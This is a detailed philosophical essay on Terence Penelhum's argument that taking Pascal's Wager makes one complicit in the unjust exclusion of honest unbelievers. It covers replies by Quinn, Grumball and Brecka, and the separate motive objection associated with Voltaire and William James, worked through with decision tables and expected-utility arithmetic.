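# Penelhum's moral objection to Pascal's Wager

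## What did Penelhum find immoral in Pascal's Wager?

Pascal's Wager is an argument for seeking belief in God that doesn't rely on proof that God exists. Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), the French mathematician who founded probability theory with Pierre de Fermat, made it in the *Pensées*, his notes for an unfinished defence of Christianity. Robbins (2015), in *Pascal and the Therapy of Faith*, dates the fragment to 1655 or later. Pascal wrote that reason cannot settle whether God exists. Yet everyone has to live either as if God exists or as if he doesn't, and only the first can bring an infinite reward.

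The philosopher of religion Terence Penelhum objected to the wager on moral grounds, while most critics have questioned the infinite prize, the probability, or the assumption that there is just one God to bet on. He argued that the wager needs a God who denies people eternal life for not believing in him, including some who are not to blame for their unbelief. He thought this was unjust, and that whoever takes the wager sides with the injustice. This differs from the more familiar objection that a good God would not reward people who seek belief for gain, which is not clearly Penelhum's.

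### The table behind the wager

Wagering for God means either believing in God or living in a way meant to bring about belief; commentators disagree over which Pascal intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* lays out the choice as a decision table, which gives the value of each act if God exists and if he doesn't. If God exists, wagering for him brings infinite happiness. On the usual reading, every other outcome has finite value.

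The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* gives a believer's life 250 units of happiness if there is no God and an unbeliever's life 200, on the ground that atheists miss the comforts of religion. Swapping the two figures makes the example harder for Pascal, because religious observance then makes a life less happy. The example also assumes that if God exists, an unbeliever lives the same life as if there were no God and then dies for good.

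| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | 200 |
| Wager against God | 250 | 250 |

Now take somebody who puts the chance that God exists at 1 in 1,000. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability:

- Wagering for God: (0.001 × ∞) + (0.999 × 200) = ∞
- Wagering against God: (0.001 × 250) + (0.999 × 250) = 250

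If the prize were finite, the better bet would depend on its size. At these odds, the prize would have to exceed 50,200 units to make wagering for God the better bet. With an infinite prize, wagering for God is the better bet even for someone who puts the chance that God exists at one in a billion. The same is true for any chance above zero, unless it is infinitely small.

The result depends heavily on the lower left cell. If a forgiving God saves everyone, that cell is ∞, both acts have infinite expected utility, and the calculation no longer favours either. A critic doesn't need full universalism, the view that God saves everyone in the end. If God saves even one unbeliever in a hundred, the lower row comes to 0.001 × 0.01 × ∞ plus some finite amount, which is still ∞. Taken strictly, then, the calculation favours belief only if God never grants eternal happiness to unbelievers, a form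 of exclusivism that is built into the table.

George Schlesinger, a defender of the wager, proposed a rule that would loosen the requirement: when several options all have infinite expected utility, bet on the most probable one. The wager would then need only a God who gives believers a better chance of salvation than unbelievers. But that policy would still need a moral defense. In *Jordan, ed., Gambling on God*, a review of a collection of essays on the wager that includes one by Schlesinger, Golding (1996) complained that the collection did not adequately address why belief should be necessary for infinite bliss, or even make it more likely.

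Pascal's own theology hardly makes excluding unbelievers look fairer. He had joined the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement. Robbins explains that they believed God's grace alone saves, that it goes to a small group of the elect, and that sinners cannot contribute to their salvation by good works. Pascal also regarded faith as God's gift, so on his view unbelievers lack faith because God has not given it to them. This fits oddly with a bet that seems open to anybody.

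The other part of the wager that matters for Penelhum is Pascal's advice to people who accept his calculation but still cannot believe. Pascal told them to copy others who had once been in the same position, by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said. He said this would lead to belief and "deaden your acuteness", the standard English translation of a French phrase that literally means "will make you a beast". Davis defends this advice as sound psychology in *Pascal on Self-Caused Belief*, arguing that nobody can decide to believe something on the spot, but a person who badly wants to believe, on a question that evidence leaves open, can arrange experiences that tend to produce belief, though this might take months or years.

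Pascal was therefore recommending a long process of changing oneself, whereas a bet at the races leaves the bettor the same person whatever happens. He said the wagerer would become "faithful, humble, grateful, generous, a sincere friend, truthful", and he counted this as a moral gain. Penelhum thought the new believer would acquire something else as well.

### The argument, step by step

Penelhum (1971), in *Religion and rationality*, an introduction to the philosophy of religion, gave the argument that later writers discuss. Set out as steps, it runs like this:

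1. The God of the wager denies eternal life to people because they do not believe in him.
2. It seems immoral to deny anyone eternal life for any offence, and especially for not believing something.
3. The only defence of such a policy is that unbelief is the unbeliever's own fault, a kind of wilful self-deception.
4. Some people doubt honestly. The defence fails for them, so the policy is unjust.
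5. Taking the wager means trying to become a person who approves of that policy.
6. Trying to become a person who approves of an injustice makes one complicit in it.
7. Prudence does not override morality. So one should not take the wager, even if it is the best bet available.

Penelhum's opening moral claim contains a broad claim and a narrower one. The broad claim is that no offence could merit the loss of eternal life. A natural argument for this is that the punishment would be disproportionate, since a human life is short, its wrongs are limited, and the loss has no end. The narrower claim is that unbelief cannot merit that loss. Somebody who thinks a murderer might deserve exclusion can still accept the narrower claim, and the rest of the argument uses only that one. Penelhum put both cautiously, writing that such a punishment "seems" immoral. Philip Quinn objects to this part of the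 argument, replying that God owes eternal happiness to nobody.

Penelhum spoke of losing eternal life, and his objection does not depend on hell. That was sensible, because interpreters disagree about what Pascal's unbeliever suffers, and an objection to the mildest version of the policy also covers the harsher ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the unbeliever's outcome as infinite punishment, while other readers take the loss to be finite. Groothuis (1994), in *Wagering Belief*, observes that Pascal stresses infinite happiness in the wager itself and does not spell out the dangers of hell, though he certainly believed in it.

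Penelhum took the defence from culpability seriously and gave it most of the middle of his argument. If unbelief is a fault, people must be free to believe. For belief to be free, God has to stay partly hidden, since nobody could reasonably doubt a God in plain view. But for unbelief to deserve blame, there must be signs good enough that a fair-minded person would accept them. Pascal thought God had struck this balance, with enough light for those who want to see and enough darkness for those who do not. Penelhum did not dismiss this idea as contradictory, but asked whether people could take in the signs of God and yet refuse to accept them as signs.

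The notion of self-deception would make this possible, and Penelhum placed self-deception somewhere between wickedness and foolishness. He quoted the theologian John Baillie, who held that the atheist denies "with the top of his mind" what he knows "from the bottom of his heart". Paul expressed an older version of this idea in his letter to the Romans, where he wrote that those who fail to honour God are without excuse because creation makes him plain. If Baillie is right about every unbeliever, the policy punishes people for a kind of dishonesty and begins to look just. Penelhum granted that people deceive themselves about many things, and he thought this was one reason why so much of what Pascal wrote about human beings rings true.

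Penelhum did not think that all unbelievers were hiding the truth from themselves. In the modern world, he wrote, people can "hear of God and yet be totally untouched in their convictions". They may even agree that something is wrong with their lives when social scientists, whom he called the priests of the twentieth century, tell them so. A follower of Baillie could say that these people are just better at deceiving themselves, but that diagnosis needs evidence besides their unbelief, or it becomes impossible to refute.

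Davis describes a former student, whom he calls Peter, a minister's son who was by Davis's account bright and incisive. Peter envied his parents their faith, was troubled by his own scepticism, and asked Davis how to make himself believe. As far as Davis knew, he never managed it. Self-deception usually serves a wish, but Peter's unbelief went against what he wanted. Davis suspects that in many such cases the trouble is spiritual rather than intellectual, which leaves some room for Baillie, but a spiritual difficulty of this sort is not obviously a fault. Peter looks like an honest unbeliever, someone who does not believe in God and is not to blame for it. Even if most atheists were fooling themselves, a rule that excluded all unbelievers would still wrong anyone like him.

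Pascal's own premises make the existence of such people harder to deny. He wrote that reason cannot decide whether God exists. Golding goes further, arguing that Pascal brought in the question of value only because he took the evidence on both sides to be equal, and that the popular version of the wager, with its tiny probabilities, therefore misreads him. If the evidence is equal, someone who examines it and remains unconvinced has not misjudged anything. Pascal would have answered that the obstacle is then the passions, the worldly attachments that keep people from a belief they have good practical reason to adopt. Perhaps people can be blamed for those. This is Pascal's best defence against the objection when someone avoids religion because it would spoil his pleasures, but it hardly applies to Peter.

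### Siding with the policy

Benefiting from a rule is not wrong merely because the rule is unjust. A person may accept a place in a lifeboat even if the captain chose the passengers unfairly. Penelhum therefore needed a link between the wagerer and the injustice, and he found it in the state of mind the wagerer aims to reach. Someone who completes Pascal's programme will worship God as perfectly good, which seems to require regarding what God does as good, including the exclusion of people like Peter. An unbeliever who begins the programme thinks that exclusion unjust, so she would be working, for her own benefit, to become someone who thinks it right.

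Pascal lists gratitude among the virtues the believer will gain. From Penelhum's perspective, this is one of the more troubling ones, because the saved would be grateful partly for a benefit that God unjustly withholds from others.

Penelhum worried that the wagerer would come to approve of a divine policy of excluding honest doubters. Some later writers describe the wagerer's connection to this policy differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary treats adopting the belief as itself complicity in an immoral plan, and Golding, reporting Quinn's treatment of what he calls the "complicity objection", speaks of complying with an immoral policy. The name has stuck, and it is a fair one, but complying differs from approving, since people can comply with a bad rule while hating it, as they do under bad governments. A wagerer can also comply with a divine policy only if there is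 one, but a convert who has learned to think it right to exclude honest doubters has acquired a bad opinion even if there is no God. Approval fits Pascal's advice better than compliance does, because the advice is about changing what one believes and cares about.

The argument differs from most other criticism of the wager in its final step. Penelhum could accept the table, the 1 in 1,000 and the infinite result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the conclusion that rationality requires you to wager for God from the conclusion that you should, which a reader of Pascal might treat as the same. The calculation supports only the first, where being rational means doing what has the highest expected utility. Morality may require something else, and what a person ought to do remains open until someone shows that rationality overrides morality when the two conflict.

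Penelhum's moral objection has to stay outside the wager's calculation of expected reward. If a defender of the wager counts complicity as a finite loss, even one of a billion units, subtracting it from an infinite reward still leaves an infinite reward, and the wager goes through as before. Penelhum's claim has to be that some things should not be done for gain, however large the gain is. People commonly accept this about betraying a friend for money, and few would say that the betrayal becomes right at a high enough price. Anyone who thinks that morality is only a matter of producing the best total outcome will not accept it, and for such a person an infinite good at stake may settle the question. The objection therefore has most force for people who already believe that morality limits the pursuit of one's own advantage.

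### What Penelhum wrote, and when

Penelhum published on the wager at least three times: an article called "Pascal's Wager" in the *Journal of Religion* in 1964, a discussion in *Religion and Rationality* in 1971, and several pages of *God and Skepticism* in 1983. The argument about honest unbelievers and complicity can be securely dated only to the 1971 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits for it. Groothuis, whose paper answers the charge that it is morally absurd to make eternal happiness depend on belief, also cites that book. *A defence of Pascal's wager* (Brown, 1984) cites the 1964 article in a footnote but doesn't describe its argument. These citations don't show whether Penelhum had already made the complicity objection in 1964, or whether the article contained his other complaint, about belief for gain.

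William James is better known than Penelhum for the motive objection, the complaint that the wagerer believes for gain. James suspected that God would enjoy turning mercenary believers away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Davis both credit the objection to him. The encyclopedia lists it among the objections to the decision table, separately from Penelhum's argument. That seems right, because if James is correct, the upper left cell is wrong for people who believe only for the reward, and the bet may not win them that reward. Penelhum's argument leaves every cell as Pascal had it and would apply equally to a wagerer with pure motives.

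Penelhum's objection also differs from the other moral objections in the encyclopedia. W. K. Clifford held that believing on insufficient evidence harms society by making people credulous. A Kantian argument is that deadening one's own mind violates a duty to oneself. Voltaire thought talk of gambling was unsuited to so serious a subject. These are all criticisms of how the wagerer behaves, and a person could make any of them while thinking God's policy is fair.

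Penelhum seems to have viewed the wager more favourably by 1983. Groothuis notes some favourable comments on it at pages 69 to 74 of *God and Skepticism*, but does not report that Penelhum withdrew the moral charge. The book deals with fideism, the view that religious faith does not need the support of reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism*, Penelhum distinguished a "conformist" kind, in which faith is loyalty to a tradition, from an "evangelical" kind, marked by passionate conviction. Pascal's advice begins with something like the conformist kind, with holy water and masses, and aims at the evangelical. This matters to the earlier argument because someone who kept up the observances out of loyalty, but never came to hold the convictions, might never approve of God's policy either.

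Davis calls the discussion in the same book helpful and credits Penelhum with recognising that Pascal's choice is forced: anyone who tries to stay neutral is, for practical purposes, wagering against God. This also applies to someone who accepts Penelhum's 1971 moral argument and refuses the wager on principle. If Pascal's God exists, that person loses eternal life along with the honest unbelievers.

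## Is it unjust to save only believers, and does wagering endorse it?

Penelhum asks people to turn down what may be the best bet they will ever get, so it matters a lot whether his moral objection is right. Some critics deny that God would be unjust to save only believers. Others accept that this might be unjust, but deny that wagering for God means endorsing it.

### A gift nobody has earned

Philip Quinn defended God's policy of saving only believers in a 1994 essay on moral objections to the wager. He argued that nobody can merit salvation, because whatever good people do is finite and justice never requires God to reward it with infinite happiness. On his view, God therefore wrongs no one by giving that happiness to some people and not others. Grumball (2013), in the doctoral thesis *Pascal's Wager*, reads Quinn as letting God choose on almost any ground, even hair colour, as long as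 he applies it consistently.

Pascal would probably have agreed with much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a line in which he contrasts God's justice towards the outcast with his mercy towards the elect, and calls the mercy greater. If salvation depends on mercy, nobody can demand it as a right. Golding thinks Quinn's reply is enough to defeat the complicity objection, since there is nothing wrong with siding with a policy that isn't immoral.

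Quinn's reply, however, assumes that God treats unbelievers justly and gives believers something extra. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Pascal leaves this open, and that his argument allows that their treatment may be extremely unjust. The earlier table gave the unbeliever 250 units if God exists. If that figure were minus one billion, to represent a long but finite torment, and the odds that God exists were 1 in 1,000, the expected utility of wagering against God would drop to about minus one million. The expected utility of wagering for God would still be infinite. The calculation therefore works equally well whether God lets honest unbelievers die in peace or tortures them first, but Quinn has defended only the first case.

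Brecka, in *Pascal's Wager Makes Being an Atheist Supererogatory*, borrows a related difficulty from the philosopher Theodore Sider. (The paper is an unfinished draft, and Brecka admits in a footnote that he does not yet engage with Penelhum's or Quinn's arguments.) Any standard for judging finite people has borderline cases, so God would have to send two almost identical people to opposite eternities. Belief comes in degrees, for example, so one person might die leaning slightly towards God's existence and another leaning slightly against. Quinn could reply that a giver may draw the line wherever he likes, which sounds acceptable if God is giving a gift but dreadful if he is punishing people.

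Even the milder God is open to moral criticism. Grumball imagines having an immense pile of food and the means to get it to a disaster area, but deliberately keeping it. The victims may have no claim on the food, but most people would call this close to wicked. Quinn has shown at most that God cheats nobody, and people can act very badly without cheating anybody. We usually treat generosity as optional because the giver has to give something up, but God loses nothing by granting eternal happiness and leaves no less for anyone else. Later in the thesis, Grumball agrees with Quinn that God may offer salvation to a select few, since grace is an unearned gift, but he doesn't return to the food example.

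He does suggest one way out, that God has to respect people's wishes. Someone who didn't want eternal life might be "eternally grumpy" at getting it, so God must let those who reject belief reject eternity too. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers (2019) similarly defend hell as something people choose. They quote the medieval Muslim theologian al-Ghazālī, who compared a soul that makes no preparation for the afterlife to a man who goes without warm clothes in winter and trusts God's mercy to keep out the cold.

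But that man knows it is winter. An honest unbeliever has considered the question and concluded that no winter is coming, or at least hasn't been able to conclude that one is. Similarly, a disaster victim who thinks the relief lorry is a rumour has not refused the food. Davis's former student Peter didn't reject anything either, because he wanted to believe and couldn't.

### Belief as part of the cure

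Groothuis offers a better reason than Quinn does for God to require belief. As Groothuis reads Pascal, the requirement is not arbitrary, because belief in God is a necessary part of a person's spiritual restoration, though not the whole of it. This is plausible if eternal happiness consists largely in loving God, since nobody can love someone they think is imaginary. Belief would then be necessary for enjoying heaven, as hearing is for enjoying a concert, and the comparison with hair colour would fail.

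Groothuis's account explains why people need belief to enjoy heaven, but not why they need it before they die. Peter might come to believe afterwards, when the evidence would presumably be better, and his restoration could start then. In a footnote, Grumball considers a similar arrangement, a purgatory that corrects the unbeliever for a finite time and then lets him into heaven. He recognizes that both acts would then lead to an infinite reward and differ only in their finite costs. To preserve the wager, Groothuis would need a deadline at death, and the idea of restoration gives no reason for one.

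The requirement looks even stranger if God could easily have helped people to meet it. Janzen (2011), in *Is God's belief requirement rational?*, argues that it is irrational for God both to hide and to require belief. In his example, as Grumball describes it, a rich eccentric offers a reward to anyone who likes painting and believes that the eccentric exists, but then deliberately stays out of sight. Janzen argues that God could bring everyone to believe in him and evidently has not, so he is just as unreasonable as the eccentric if he makes belief a condition of salvation.

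Janzen charges the God of the wager with irrationality, whereas Penelhum charged him with injustice. Janzen goes further, concluding that a God who hides and requires belief does not exist, because an omniscient being cannot be irrational. If that is right, the God of the wager has a probability of zero, and even an infinite prize does not make the bet worthwhile. But few people should be so certain of a philosophical argument, and anyone who gives Janzen a one per cent chance of being wrong still faces Pascal's argument.

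Grumball replies that God may have good reasons for hiding. He gives the example of drivers who brake hard as they approach a speed camera near his home. He argues that a God in plain view would have a far greater effect and would leave people hardly any free will. Pascal similarly thought that perfect clarity "would help the mind and harm the will".

This argument seems to prove too much, since devout believers already think that God sees everything they do, and neither Pascal nor Grumball regards them as having lost their freedom. Believing in an unseen observer may put less pressure on people than seeing one would. But then God could be much more evident than he is now without being in full view, and he could have given Peter as much conviction as an ordinary churchgoer has without endangering his free will.

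Grumball also suggests that God may judge people by their conduct and not require intellectual assent. Janzen could accept this, because he holds that his argument can be answered only by giving up the belief requirement. It is more of a problem for the wager, which requires a God who saves no unbelievers, because a God who judges by conduct may save the decent ones.

### Can one wager without approving?

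Grumball argues that even if the policy is unjust, one may still take the wager with a clear conscience. People boycott countries that practise apartheid in order to change them, but refusing the wager will not change God's policy, and it is not clear that it would get anyone else saved. He adds that an act is good or bad regardless of who commands it, so loving our neighbour would still be good if Satan told us to do it.

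This is a decent answer to the charge of complying with a bad policy, but Penelhum's worry was about approval, which can be wrong even when it has no effects. A case Brecka takes from David Lewis's essay "Divine Evil" illustrates this. Fritz is a neo-Nazi who adores Hitler but never hurts anyone, because he thinks only Hitler is worthy of such glorious acts. He would even hold back other neo-Nazis who wanted to hurt people. If Fritz gave up his admiration, no victim would be better off. Lewis still counts him as evil, because "it is evil to admire someone evil in full recognition" of what makes them evil.

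A believer might protest that she worships God because she thinks him just. But Fritz is sincere too, and his sincerity doesn't excuse him. A more promising difference is that Fritz admires Hitler for being cruel, whereas most believers love God for other things and find the fate of unbelievers puzzling or painful.

Grumball's best reply builds on this. He argues that a convert can approve of God without approving of the policy of saving only believers. She can trust that God understands fairness better than she does and suspend judgement about the rest.

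Trusting God in this way is humble, and many believers live with it. But the person considering the wager has no grounds for such trust yet, since all she knows of this God is that he may exist and may exclude honest people. It is also unclear what she would be trusting him to have done. If she trusts that it was fair to exclude Peter, she has accepted the policy on authority and so indirectly approved of it. If she trusts that God found some way to save Peter, her conscience is clear, but she no longer believes in the God who made the wager worth taking.

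A convert could easily end up with this second kind of trust, which leaves a gap in Penelhum's argument. His argument requires that the wagerer be on course to approve of exclusivism, but she may come to accept a kinder theology instead. She would still have wagered because the harsher one might be true.

Grumball also compares wagering with listening to a child murderer who claims that anyone who studied his reasons would join him. Grumball says that looking at the reasons would not be immoral and that refusing to look would be prejudice. That is fair, but Pascal prescribed far more than looking at reasons. A closer comparison would be attending the murderer's meetings for months, copying his followers and dulling one's critical sense in the hope of coming to agree with him.

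Brecka's own argument is a parable. A farmer hears that a neighbouring ruler, the Royal, will soon annex his village. The Royal has ended poverty and loves all loyal subjects, but everyone must swear fealty, and those who refuse go to a dungeon. Some say they are tortured there for life, others that they die quickly and painlessly. The farmer worries that swearing would make him complicit. The traveller who brought the news tells him that this is "no time for senseless moralizing". Brecka concludes that the farmer ought not to swear, or at least that doing so would be bad, though we might excuse him for wanting to save himself.

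One difference between the parable and the wager strengthens the moral objection, and another weakens it. The oathless know that the Royal exists and decide to refuse. Honest unbelievers are more like villagers who take the traveller's story for a legend, and a ruler who punished them for that would be worse than the Royal. The second difference is the dungeon, which accounts for much of what seems evil in the Royal. Brecka says replacing it with banishment would not help much. But suppose the oathless keep their farms and live as before, while those who swear receive a generous pension. It is then hard to see anything evil in the Royal, or in swearing. Quinn's God resembles this second ruler, at least as long as the farms don't fail while the Royal has grain to spare.

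Brecka argues that refusing to wager is supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what morality requires. Even if people think God's policy is probably just, they run some risk of siding with evil, and he thinks it praiseworthy to avoid that risk at great personal sacrifice. He compares this to the case of a builder whose boss orders him to demolish a derelict house when there is a very small chance that teenagers are inside. It would be good of the builder to refuse, though he may lose his job and his home if he does.

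The builder's refusal might save lives, however, whereas refusing the wager saves nobody, as Grumball pointed out. Refusing carries a moral risk too, because turning away from God may itself be wrong if he exists, is good and deserves worship. Brecka considers only the practical disadvantages of refusing, so he hasn't shown that wagering against God is the morally cautious choice.

### If God saves everyone

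Brecka combines the two disputes into a dilemma in which Pascal's argument fails whether or not universalism is true. If universalism is false, God shuts unbelievers out and wagering for him is immoral. If it is true, there is no point in wagering.

The wagerer does not know which of these is the case. Say she gives a chance of 1 in 1,000 to a God who saves only believers and 9 in 1,000 to a God who saves everyone. By the ordinary arithmetic of infinity, wagering and not wagering both have infinite expected utility, so the mere possibility of universalism seems to defeat the wager. Golding considers this a serious problem and thinks Quinn makes it worse. If God owes happiness to nobody and gives it freely, there is no obvious reason why he should be less likely to give it to everyone than to believers alone. Grumball would ignore the universalist God, since we get eternal life from him whatever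 we do.

Jackson and Rogers have a method that makes Grumball's thought precise. They compare infinite rewards by adding up the happiness over longer and longer finite periods and seeing how the totals compare in the long run. If heaven is worth 10 units a day, the wagerer can expect the following for each day of the afterlife:

- Wagering for God: (0.001 × 10) + (0.009 × 10) = 0.10 units
- Wagering against God: (0.001 × 0) + (0.009 × 10) = 0.09 units

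The difference is only 0.01 units a day, but it adds up forever. If a religious life leaves her 50 units worse off on earth, 5,000 days of afterlife make up for it. Jackson and Rogers work through a larger example with eight worldviews, in which universalism adds the same amount to every option and so does not change their ranking.

So a wagerer who merely thinks universalism is possible still has a reason to bet. But the two figures differ only because of the 1-in-1,000 chance that God saves only believers. She is betting because God might shut unbelievers out, which leaves her open to Penelhum's objection. Brecka's dilemma therefore still applies despite her uncertainty.

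Jackson and Rogers also reply to the convinced universalist that heaven might have levels, with ten units of happiness a day on one and twelve on another. Everyone would get in and have infinite happiness, but they would still have a reason to aim for the higher level.

Brecka asks whether people can move between the levels. If they can't, he says, God blocks those who long to come closer to him and sets up a permanent hierarchy among people who ought to relate as equals. If they can, every level is open to everyone, however they wagered, so the wager is again pointless.

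He treats the levels people can climb too hastily. Suppose an unbeliever needs 1,000 years to reach the higher level. At two units a day, the delay loses them 730,000 units. For someone who puts the chance of such a God at 1 in 1,000, wagering has an expected gain of 730 units, well above the 50 they give up by wagering. At one in a billion, the expected gain is less than a thousandth of a unit, and wagering is a bad bet. The universalist may therefore have a reason to wager, but only an ordinary finite one that depends on the odds, whereas Pascal's argument was supposed to work at almost any odds.

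Fixed levels keep the stake infinite, because a shortfall of two units a day continues forever. They also make the injustice much smaller, since nobody suffers the loss of eternal life that Penelhum objected to. Quinn's point about unearned gifts is far more persuasive when even the least favoured person is happy forever. This is probably the wager's best way out of the dilemma, but the wager still requires God to give the extra happiness for belief. If he rewarded kindness or honesty instead, Peter might end up on the higher level, and an unbeliever who wanted to join him there would do better to become kinder or more honest.

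## Would God reward belief that begins in self-interest?

Even a God who saves only believers might care why they believe. Pascal's wagerer starts looking for God because the prize is infinite, and many people find that motive distasteful. This complaint is much older than Penelhum's objection. Voltaire and William James are the two writers best known for it, but they were making different points.

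### Voltaire and James

The earlier version is in Voltaire's *Oeuvres complètes*, among remarks on the *Pensées* that he first published in 1734. He found the talk of winnings "un peu indécent et puéril" (a little indecent and childish), and he denied that an interest in believing something is evidence for it. If someone promised him the empire of the world for agreeing with them, he would wish with all his heart that they were right, but he couldn't believe it until they proved it. He also asked what interest anyone has in believing Pascal if, as Pascal's own theology holds, God has chosen very few people and nobody can do anything to join them.

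These remarks don't suggest that God would turn the wagerer away. The Amis de Port-Royal class them as misreadings in *Dieu à pile ou face* (2015) and point out that Pascal did not offer the wager as a proof that God exists. Voltaire's question about the elect is harder to dismiss, because people gain nothing by wagering if it doesn't make them any more likely to be among the elect.

Condorcet, who published an edition of the *Pensées* in 1776, came closer to the modern objections. In the *Notes de Voltaire et de Condorcet sur les pensées de Pascal*, he complained that recommending belief in immortality because it makes others trust us is good only for producing hypocrites. Another note anticipates Penelhum. Pascal had compared the indifferent unbeliever to a prisoner who has one hour to find out his sentence and spends it amusing himself. Condorcet replied that a prisoner who knew he was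 innocent, trusted his judges and had no way to learn the verdict could reasonably wait in peace. A doubter could do the same if he thought a just God would not make people's future depend on knowledge beyond their reach.

The idea that God would refuse to reward belief that begins in self-interest comes from James's 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*. He wrote that a faith adopted "after such a mechanical calculation" would lack the inner soul of real faith. If we were in God's place, he added, "we should probably take particular pleasure in cutting off believers of this pattern". He didn't argue for this, but guessed at God's response from how he imagined he would feel himself.

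The remark is also an aside in a lecture that defends holding religious beliefs without proof. James mainly objected that Pascal's argument cannot move people who aren't already drawn to religion, and his Protestant audience wasn't drawn to masses and holy water. He thought the argument was "a regular clincher" for people who already had some tendency to believe. He didn't say whether God would be kinder to them, but the faith he despised was one based only on the calculation. Davis's former student Peter wanted to believe, so that description hardly fits him.

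James predicts that God would not reward mercenary belief. A separate objection is that a God who did reward it would be unworthy of worship, like a king who promotes his flatterers. Only James's prediction, if true, would change the payoffs in Pascal's decision table. If the moral objection is right, the wagerer still gets her infinite happiness, but from a God she ought not to admire. The two objections are also hard to combine, because someone who thinks that God is perfectly good and that mercenary faith is contemptible will expect him not to reward it, and so will have no reason to blame him.

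The charge that God would be wrong to reward belief that begins in self-interest is weak on its own. A music teacher may give a prize to a pupil who began practising in order to win it, provided the pupil now plays well. The charge is stronger if God also excludes unbelievers. He might then admit a gambler who calculated his way into belief, but shut out Peter, who tried to believe and failed, and a woman who thought it dishonest to cultivate a belief for gain. God would be rewarding the gambler for his skill at persuading himself and penalising the woman for her scruple. But most of the wrong lies in the exclusion, which was Penelhum's complaint, since few people would begrudge the gambler his place if God let all three in.

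### Outgrowing the motive

Pascal expected the wagerer to stop calculating eventually. In the Port-Royal edition of the *Pensées*, which the Amis de Port-Royal quote, the editors explain that he only wanted to show unbelievers, on their own principles, that believing would be to their advantage and that they ought to choose it if the choice depended on their will. On this reading, self-interest only gets people to start looking. Lebens and Statman (2023), in *Religion, hypocrisy, and betting on secularity*, connect Pascal's advice with a maxim from the Talmud that it is better to do the right thing for the wrong reason than not to do it at all, because people who do so tend to come to do it for the right reason.

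People do change in this way. A man who joins a choir to meet women may still be singing at seventy, long after he has married. But Wetzel (1993) remarks in a footnote in *Infinite Return* that converts notoriously underestimate how much of their old way of life they carry into the new one. The change also takes time, and a seeker might die in her first month of attending mass, while her motive is still the reward.

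Another worry is that nobody can plan to be sincere. In *Reversing Pascal*, Smilansky (2022) considers people who plan to sin for most of their lives and repent at the end. He argues that this strategy is risky because genuine contrition would have to include being sorry for the plan itself. The wagerer is better placed, because a convert who has come to love God need not regret having sought him, though she may be embarrassed by her original motive.

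George Schlesinger thought the wagerer had no reason to be embarrassed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answered the charge that greed is incompatible with piety by arguing that the pleasure of salvation is "of the most exalted kind", and that seeking it, if it is greed at all, is "a noble greed that is to be acclaimed". His defence depends on what the wagerer thinks she is getting. If heaven consists in loving God, then anyone who wants heaven for what it is already wants to love God, and her motive is hardly mercenary. But the wager's decision table represents salvation only as ∞, so a man who pictures heaven as an endless beach holiday could place the same bet, and Schlesinger's defence would not apply to him.

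Golding thinks Pascal has a much better answer available. Religious people hope for a condition that is infinitely good as well as infinitely happy, so someone who set self-interest aside would still have a reason to wager. Golding suggests that Pascal wrote about happiness because he assumed that his readers were selfish, and that he could easily have changed the terms for anyone else. (Wetzel observes that defenders of the wager no longer like to describe their opponents this way, partly out of good manners.)

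Golding's reply answers James, since a God who despises people who believe for personal gain has no reason to reject someone who is pursuing the good. But it makes Penelhum's objection harder to avoid, because a person who wagers for the sake of goodness will presumably mind that God shuts out honest unbelievers, while a purely selfish wagerer may not.

Rota (2016), in *A Better Version of Pascal's Wager*, argues that a serious commitment to living a Christian life is rational for anyone who reasonably puts the probability of Christianity at one half or more. He designed this version to avoid moral objections to the use of practical reasons, as well as problems about infinity. It seems more honest than Pascal's. Someone who thinks Christianity is as likely as not isn't defying the evidence, and she can commit to a way of life while admitting that she is unsure. She also resembles the half-believers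 whom James thought Pascal could win over.

But Rota's argument applies to fewer people. It gives no reason to wager to someone who puts the chance that God exists at 1 in 1,000, whereas the popular version of the wager was meant to persuade even her. It also doesn't answer Penelhum's objection, because a higher probability that God exists doesn't make it fairer for God to exclude honest unbelievers.

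### What doubt about the reward does to the bet

None of these replies guarantees that God will accept a self-interested seeker. Let q be the chance that he rewards one, if he exists. Suppose the chance that he exists is 1%, the reward is a large but finite 1,000,000 units, and a religious life costs 2,000 units whether he exists or not. The expected gain from wagering is:

(0.01 × q × 1,000,000) − 2,000 = 10,000q − 2,000

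| Chance that God rewards the seeker (q) | Expected gain, finite reward | Expected gain, infinite reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8,000 | ∞ |
| 20% | 0 | ∞ |
| 10% | −1,000 | ∞ |
| 0% | −2,000 | −2,000 |

If the reward is finite, anyone who puts q, the chance that God would reward such a believer, below 20% should keep her 2,000 units. But if the reward is infinite, James's suspicion makes no difference unless q is exactly zero. James wrote only that we would "probably" enjoy turning such believers away, which leaves some chance that God would accept them. A critic who wants to defeat the wager this way must be certain that God rejects every self-interested seeker, including those who later become sincere.

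James's point may still affect how a person should wager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there may be several ways to wager for God, with different rewards, and the table would then need more rows. Suppose q is 10% for a seeker who stays mercenary and 90% for one who works on her motives. Both have infinite expected utility, but Schlesinger's rule of betting on the most probable infinite reward favours the second. So does Jackson and Rogers's day-by-day comparison. If heaven is worth 10 units a day, the first seeker can expect 0.01 units a day and the second 0.09.

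A God who punishes self-interested seekers forever is a more serious problem. Even if the chance of such a God is one in a million, the wagerer has to subtract an infinite loss from an infinite gain, and ∞ − ∞ has no defined value. The idea of such a God also appears outside philosophy. Lebens and Statman quote a verse of the Quran that promises hypocrites the fire of hell forever, although a wagerer who has become sincere is no longer a hypocrite. The comparison has a defined answer again if gains and losses are counted per day. If the punishing God inflicts 10 units of misery a day on mercenary seekers and leaves everyone else alone, the seeker who expected to gain 0.01 units a day comes out ahead only if the chance of that God is below 1 in 1,000. She then has to estimate the odds of different Gods, which Pascal's argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

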